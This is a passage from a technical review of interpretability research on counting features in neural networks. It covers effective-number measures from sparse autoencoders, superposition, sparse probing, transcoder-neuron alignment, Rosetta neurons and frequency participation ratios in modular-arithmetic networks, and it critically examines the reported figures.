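A high correlation shows that F/N ranks the models approximately correctly, but it would be just as high if every value were half the correct one. Within each model, all features were also equally likely to be active and had the same range of strengths, so the test did not cover layers in which a few features account for most of the activity.

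### Larger dictionaries

An autoencoder with more directions may describe the same activations in finer detail. For example, a small one may have a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one has separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the method inevitably splits features that form a hierarchy. This splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the broader feature.

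If a feature with a share s of the activity splits into m equal parts, the entropy rises by s ln m and F grows by a factor of m^s. Splitting a feature that has 1 percent of the activity into three equal parts therefore raises F by only 1.1 percent. If every feature splits this way, F triples, even though the layer itself hasn't changed.

The splitting may never reach a finest level. Suppose two neurons represent the day of the year as a point on a circle. An autoencoder with 12 evenly spaced directions, of which only the nearest is active, gives F = 12 and F/N = 6. With 365 directions the ratio is 182.5, but the layer still represents a single angle. Bereska and colleagues mention such circular features among the cases that violate their assumptions.

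One experiment tested whether F levels off in practice, using a task with a limited number of meaningful features. The input consists of three groups of four bits and a signal that selects one group, and the network has to decide whether that group contains an odd number of ones. For a layer of 64 neurons, the autoencoder's size ranged from 32 to 1,024 directions. F leveled off when the penalty coefficient was at least 0.1, but kept growing over the whole range when it was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

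Once F plateaus, it no longer depends on the size of the dictionary. It could still be wrong, because a penalty that is too strong can also keep the count from growing.

Larger autoencoders split features, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some of their directions also combine several directions from a smaller autoencoder. The larger dictionary is therefore not simply a more detailed version of the smaller one, and it is unclear which dictionary's features a researcher should count.

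*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the data determine the dictionary. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most K features with non-negative strengths, and that the inputs contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations. Any dictionary with even one direction fewer must then use at least twice as many directions for some input. In principle, a researcher could therefore find the right dictionary size by removing directions until some input suddenly takes many more directions to describe. But features in a hierarchy do not occur in every combination. For example, text cannot contain a base64 digit without containing base64. The guarantee therefore seems least applicable to hierarchical features, which are the most likely to split.

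An autoencoder can also count too few features. The July 2026 audit trained one with 128 directions on a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Two of these features each matched a direction almost perfectly, with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.999, but that direction never became active when the feature was present. Each was the exact opposite of another feature that used the same direction, and the encoder allows only positive strengths. Autoencoders may therefore miss features in opposite pairs, which are one of the simplest forms of superposition.

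### Dropout, sorting and grokking

Bereska and colleagues used the parity task to measure the effect of dropout in networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. F fell steadily, by up to half, as the dropout rate increased, and it fell most in the narrow networks. Redundant copies of features may have left room for fewer distinct ones, but accuracy fell along with F, so the networks may have learned less of the task.

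The best evidence that F can be close to a real count comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some were trained normally, and others were compiled from a program with a known method. F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions, so F/N was only about 0.27.

The researchers then forced the networks to work with fewer dimensions. F/N rose towards 1 but did not exceed it. When they removed more dimensions, F fell with N, and eventually the networks stopped working. A plausible reason F did not exceed N is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, whereas superposition depends on features being rare. Performance declined just as F reached N, which supports a literal interpretation of F, though only for two small tasks.

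F was also measured during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. The network was trained on addition modulo 53, with 40 percent of all pairs of numbers in the training set. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Over the training run, F had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity. Two unrelated quantities that both decline during training would also be correlated, so the timing of the drop is more informative than the correlation.

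### Adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. If so, training a network on such examples, called adversarial training, should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that F could rise or fall. On simple image datasets, it rose to as much as twice its original value when the network had to distinguish two classes, and fell by up to 60 percent with ten classes. The change also depended on width, as networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network for classifying photographs, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones.

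They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one without it must drop some. They cannot explain some exceptions to this trend. With three classes, for instance, moderate adversarial training raised F but stronger training lowered it below its starting value.

These results are strong evidence against a universal fall in F, but weaker evidence about the number of features, because F also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly. For example, if a layer keeps the same 100 features but the share of the most active one falls from 90 to 50 percent, with the others dividing the rest equally, F rises from 2.2 to 19.9.

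### Two figures for Pythia-70M

The only pretrained language model in the study is Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters. Bereska and colleagues used 20,000 samples of text and existing autoencoders with 32,768 directions for each part of the model. F was highest for the MLPs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for the attention layers. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle layers, then rose again before a final decline.

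The paper gives two different values of F for the MLP with the highest count. The text gives 5,600, with 21,000 active directions, while a figure caption gives the peak as 10,000. Both give the MLP's compression as 20 times.

The autoencoder's input has 512 dimensions, so 10,000 effective features correspond to a ratio of 19.5, and 5,600 to a ratio of 10.9. It is therefore an error to pair the 20-fold compression with 5,600 rather than 10,000. The paper does not explain why it gives two values of F, and its arithmetic is not enough to tell which is correct. A careful citation would give the ratio as between 11 and 20.

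F values of 5,600 and 10,000 are both possible with 21,000 active directions. Bereska and colleagues report that the activity follows a power law, so it falls as a power of a direction's rank. An exponent of about 0.80 would give the lower value, and an exponent of about 0.67 would give the higher one. Fairly small differences in the many weak directions can therefore almost double F.

The autoencoder takes the MLP's output as its input, so the 512 dimensions are not strictly neurons. For this model, F/N is better described as effective features per dimension.

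### How many neurons the features need

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem. Under this theorem, if someone draws features at random with probabilities pᵢ and sends their names in a long message, the average length per name can be as short as if there were only F equally likely names.

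Giving common names short codes and rare names long ones reduces the average code length. The same method can't reduce the number of dimensions a layer needs, because a rare feature takes up a whole dimension if it is to be perpendicular to all the others, just as a common one does.

For a layer where one of 100 features has 90 percent of the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, the entropy is

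H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/99) = 0.095 + 0.690 = 0.785

and F is about 2.2. Storing all 100 features without overlap nevertheless takes 100 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues themselves give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features and an F of 50, because most of the features are rarely active.

A layer can therefore be in superposition even though F is smaller than N. For example, in a layer of three neurons, the first neuron might carry the common feature, with an average strength of 9. On each input, exactly one of the other 99 features is active, with a strength of 1. The vectors of these 99 features are evenly spaced around a circle in the plane of the other two neurons.

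Neighbouring vectors on the circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.998. To read back a feature, one can project the activations onto its vector, subtract 0.998, apply ReLU and multiply by 500. The result is 1 for the active feature and approximately 0 for all the others. A simple decoder can therefore recover all 100 features from the layer's three dimensions, but F/N is only 0.73.

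The number of neurons needed also depends on how many features are active at once, which the shares do not measure. For 100 features with equal shares, F is always 100. If exactly one of them is active on each input, with a strength of 1, two neurons are enough, by the same construction. If the strengths of all 100 vary independently on every input, a linear code that preserves them all needs 100 neurons.

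General results about recovering features have the same dependence, and none of their formulas contains the shares pᵢ. Let d be the number of features, and k the largest number active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear decoder with a fixed error tolerance needs a width that grows roughly as k² log d. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width proportional to k log(d/k), if the feature vectors are suitably arranged. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) emphasises that the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the decoder is linear.

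A value of F below N thus does not rule out superposition. A value above N is better evidence for it, because F cannot exceed the number of active directions. But this inference holds only if the directions are distinct features of the network, and the circle example shows that they may not be.

### Comparing networks instead of counting features

Bereska and colleagues assume that each direction of the autoencoder corresponds to one feature of the network and that features combine by addition. They also assume that a feature's strength reflects its importance to the computation and that features contribute information independently of one another. They expect their measure to work best when features are about equally important, and list extreme inequality among the conditions in which it fails.

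Activity in Pythia-70M is uneven, though far less so than in the example with a 90 percent share. With an exponent of 0.80, the most active direction would have about 3 percent of the total, but the reported F of 5,600 is still only about a quarter of the number of active directions.

For these reasons, they advise against reading F as a literal number of features. They recommend comparing networks using the same kind of autoencoder, dictionary size and penalty, so that errors common to both networks cancel.

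Some errors remain even in such a comparison, because a change in training can also affect how evenly the network uses its features or how well the autoencoder reconstructs them. A comparison should therefore include the reconstruction error and the number of active directions for each network. If the errors are similar and both F and the number of active directions rise, the network may well have gained features. If F rises while the number of active directions stays the same, the simpler explanation is that the network uses the same features more evenly.

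## What has been measured in trained networks

Researchers have published many figures for the number of neurons a trained network uses for something, but few are effective numbers computed from shares. Most count the neurons that are enough to detect a concept or produce a behaviour. Others count the features a single neuron responds to, which is a property of a column of the feature table rather than a row.

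### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons it takes to detect a feature in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons of a layer. If a probe with k = 1 detects the feature almost perfectly, one neuron is enough. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread across several neurons. This count applies to a row of the table, which covers one feature and many neurons, but it doesn't involve shares.

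Finding the best k neurons is difficult, because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains more than two quadrillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small k they then used an exact optimisation method. For larger k they trained a series of probes, each restricted to the neurons that had the largest coefficients in the previous probe.

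"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" applied sparse probing to seven Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 features, including the language of a document, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and people's occupations. All the activations came from directly after the MLP's nonlinear function, so each coordinate corresponded to one neuron.

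The result depends on which examples without the feature are used. If a dataset for "politician" contains only people's names, the probe may select a neuron that responds to politics in general. If the other examples are random words, it may select one that responds to any person.

In early layers, combinations of several neurons represented features such as the compound word "social security", and each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated word sequences. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed to be dedicated to a broad property of the text, such as being Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into more specific features, and many did not change.

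Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They infer this indirectly from weight statistics, interpreted with the help of toy models. They add that their methods cannot conclusively show that a neuron is monosemantic.

### Why a probe's count differs from an effective number

Suppose that a feature raises 100 neurons equally, each by δ standard deviations of its own independent Gaussian noise, and that half of the inputs have the feature. The best k-sparse probe adds up k of these neurons. The difference between the two class averages is then k times as large as for one neuron, but the noise is only √k times as large, so the probe's accuracy is

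Φ(½ δ √k)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Neurons allowed | Accuracy for δ = 4 | Accuracy for δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

The effective number is 100 for both the strong and the weak feature, whatever the order and the kind of share. But one neuron is enough to detect the strong feature, while detecting the weak one equally accurately takes all 100. A probe that succeeds with few neurons therefore shows that those neurons are sufficient, but the feature may be on many others too.

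The probe's count can also be too high. In the two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, only one channel carries the signal, but a probe must also put weight on the second to subtract the disturbance.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input through many sparse features. On a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, sparse probes on neurons did at least as well as probes on transcoder features in every model tested. The exception was detecting bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words, so they built a larger test with 1,500 bigrams.

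Even there, the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a random example with the bigram scores higher than a random one without it. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, they found that the transcoder features had fired on the right bigram in 75.6 percent of cases and the neurons in almost none.

The two results are compatible because bigrams are rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2 percent of examples without the bigram score higher than an example with it. If the bigram makes up one in 100,000 positions in ordinary text, and the AUC is the same there, then about 1,200 other positions score higher for each occurrence of the bigram. The neuron is therefore useful for classifying the bigram even though it mostly responds to something else.

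### Neurons that control a behaviour

Circuit studies count the neurons that affect an output. Arora and colleagues found more accurate circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by using a better method for attributing the output to neurons. Keeping about 200 of the MLP activations this method identified, and replacing all the others with their averages, reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 2,000.

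Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 percent of the output score. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The "Texas" group had two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states.

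The count does not establish that the Texas feature has an effective number of 2, because the threshold excludes neurons with small effects, the selection by description excludes neurons that are hard to describe, and the count combines two layers.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons. Removing the features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The 28 neurons respond to several periodic patterns in the numbers, so 28 is the number of neurons involved in the task, not the number that a single feature is spread across.

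### Transcoder features that match one neuron

The most extensive evidence on how learned features line up with neurons also comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Like an autoencoder feature, a transcoder feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. They call a feature a neuron feature if both directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

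The threshold is far above chance, because the best match among 20,480 random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B would have a cosine of about 0.08.

The following figures are for a layer two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with transcoders of about 262,000 features and a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features | Share of all features | Share of all activations |
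|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15,360 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most of the activity, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The capacity account predicts this if frequent features get their own neurons. The share of features that are neuron features is harder to interpret. Even with separate units for positive and negative activations, the largest model's layer has only 43,008 units, so its 97,000 neuron features average more than two per unit.

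Neuron features were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and made up more than half of the activity from the middle layers onwards. Sparse probing showed a similar contrast between early and middle layers. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that the figures for early layers vary with how the transcoder was trained.

A neuron that matches a feature is not necessarily monosemantic. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but clearly harder over their full range of activations.

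The features that match no neuron may reflect the transcoder more than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and almost half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, the encoders of the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions. The measured spread of such vectors would therefore partly reflect their random starting weights.

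The encoders' starting directions also affect how many features align with neurons. Starting them at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore fit the same layer equally well but differ greatly in how concentrated their features appear, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to validate a measurement of spread.

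### Few direct measurements of decoder columns

The neuron-feature test checks whether a single neuron dominates each row. A feature that fails the test could be spread across 3 neurons or 3,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski give one intermediate example, in which transcoder features for the colour red mix two to four neurons. They did not measure how common such combinations are and have no method for describing combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

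Few participation ratios or other Hill numbers seem to have been published for the decoder columns of recent language models. One of the few direct figures comes from Bricken and colleagues, who counted 27 neurons for an Arabic-script feature. That count depends on a threshold and covers a single feature in a small model.

Many public autoencoders are hard to use for this measurement because they describe a layer's output or the residual stream instead of its neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder column from such an autoencoder has 4,096 entries, none of which corresponds to an MLP neuron. To convert a column for the MLP output into neurons, one would have to write it as a weighted sum of the output vectors of the layer's 14,336 neurons. This gives 4,096 equations with 14,336 unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights would usually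 spread the feature over nearly all the neurons, while minimising the sum of absolute weights would give a solution with at most 4,096 non-zero weights. The effective number would depend heavily on this choice.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, avoid the problem by working with the neurons' activations directly. They put the activations into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

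A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature vector with one entry per neuron, and Y contains the non-negative strength of each feature on each token. Entries of Z can be negative. The columns of Z are the right kind of vector for measuring spread, but the method keeps only the largest p percent of the entries in each column and sets the rest to zero. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, p = 1 would give every feature about 143 neurons. The choice of p therefore determines the number of non-zero entries, and any Hill number computed from the columns also depends on it.

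Experiments by Shafran and colleagues show that sparse combinations of neurons can work well. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. Adding the features to the activations also steered the models' text better than public autoencoder features or mean-difference vectors did. Like sparse probing, these tests show that a limited set of neurons is sufficient. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, systematic large-scale comparisons with autoencoders are still scarce.

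Related features also overlapped. The features for the days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. In the feature table, the rows for these features have several non-zero entries, and so do the columns for the shared neurons.

### Neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines how neurons change as models grow. It focuses on "Rosetta neurons", its term for neurons that behave similarly in independently trained models.

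To find matching neurons, the researchers ran the same 10 million tokens of text through two language models of similar size from different families. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The rule has no minimum correlation, but untrained networks produced few matches and showed no trend with size.

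The language models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of all neurons would fall by a factor of 3 to 7. The exponents for image models were in the same range.

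This measure counts recurring neurons, so it is not one of the four quantities in the feature table. To test whether the neurons were also becoming more monosemantic, which is a question about columns, Dravid and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, then took the excess kurtosis of those similarities. A high value means the neuron promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens much more strongly than the rest. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for all other neurons.

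The kurtosis is computed over vocabulary tokens, not neurons. By the kurtosis identity, an excess kurtosis near zero corresponds to an effective number of about a third of the vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how many neurons carry a feature. Nor is it strong evidence that a neuron is polysemantic, because a neuron that responds only to Python code may affect later layers without favouring particular tokens. A random output vector would also have an excess near zero.

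Dravid and colleagues describe their measures of monosemanticity as proxies. For image models they used a different measure, asking GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. The test covers only the strongest activations, which is a common weakness of such tests.

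Their explanation extends the capacity account. They assume that the importance of features falls as a power of their rank, r^(−β), and that a network divides a limited budget among features to isolate each from interference. The number of features free enough of interference to recur is then proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective with scale, but it assumes that a neuron recurs because one feature dominates it, whereas a neuron with the same mixture of features in both networks would match just as well.

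The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from one neuron in Pythia-6.9B. Dravid and colleagues used its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected, was 0.98 out of 1. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This test is in effect a sparse probe with k = 1, so it shows that one neuron is enough to identify JavaScript functions but not how many other neurons also carry that information.

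### How many concepts a neuron responds to

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also studies columns. For each concept in a dataset, such as nouns or verbs, it lists the 80 units with the highest average activation and measures how far the lists overlap. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent in Gemma 2 2B itself and about 18 percent in an autoencoder with 16,000 directions.

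The paper concludes that autoencoders reduce polysemanticity. But its "neurons" in the language model are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which need not be meaningful axes. The ranking uses average activation rather than the change a concept causes, so a coordinate that is large on all text will appear on every list. Such outlier coordinates could produce much of the overlap.

The second measure is less crude because it compares the distributions of a unit's activations for different concepts. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average was 0.405 for the model, 0.621 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 for one with 65,000 directions. A unit automatically scores 1 if it is active for only one concept. This favours autoencoders, because a direction that is active on very few inputs may be active for only one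 concept by chance.

Neurons can specialise without an autoencoder. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on regression problems with clustered inputs. Many neurons aligned with features that matter in only one region of the input space, and a substantial fraction of those neurons were active mainly on inputs from a single cluster.

### Frequencies in modular arithmetic

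In small networks that learn arithmetic, researchers know the candidate features in advance and can compute a participation ratio over them. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Such networks represent each number by waves of different frequencies, out of (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies.

For each hidden neuron, the researchers calculated how the squared size of its input weights is divided among the frequencies, and computed the participation ratio from these shares. This is a column measurement because it counts frequencies per neuron. They averaged the ratio over the neurons of each network, counting neurons with larger weights more heavily. In the 251 configurations with a test accuracy above 99 percent, the median average was 1.139 and the maximum was 1.76, so a typical neuron carried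 essentially one frequency.

Networks that failed to generalise could have higher ratios, up to 6.61 across all configurations. Every value above 3 came from a network that had little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a test accuracy of at most 90.3 percent. Whether each neuron has one frequency therefore depends on how the network was trained and is not fixed by the architecture.

Concentrated columns do not imply concentrated rows here. For p = 47 there are 23 frequencies, so if 128 neurons carry one frequency each and use all of them, the average frequency is on 5.6 neurons. (A frequency has both a sine and a cosine part, so it takes two feature vectors to describe it.)

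Kam and colleagues also added up the squared weights at each frequency over all neurons and computed the same ratio for the whole layer. This gives an effective number of frequencies in use, which is closest to the number of features in the layer. It rose with the number of neurons, and one might take this as a sign that wider networks need more features. But chance predicts nearly the same increase. Suppose that each of h neurons picks one of K frequencies at random and that all neurons are equally strong. The formula for the Simpson index of a small sample, with a true index of 1/K and h observations, then gives an effective number of about hK/(h + K − 1). For p = 47, the prediction is close to the measured values:

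| Hidden neurons | Measured | Predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 22.4 | 19.6 |

Across all widths and primes, this formula accounts for 91 percent of the variance in the measured values, although it has no adjustable parameters and includes no information about the task. The layer's ratio was also a poor predictor of performance when Kam and colleagues compared different primes. Among networks with about 20 effective frequencies, test loss varied by a factor of 2,500.
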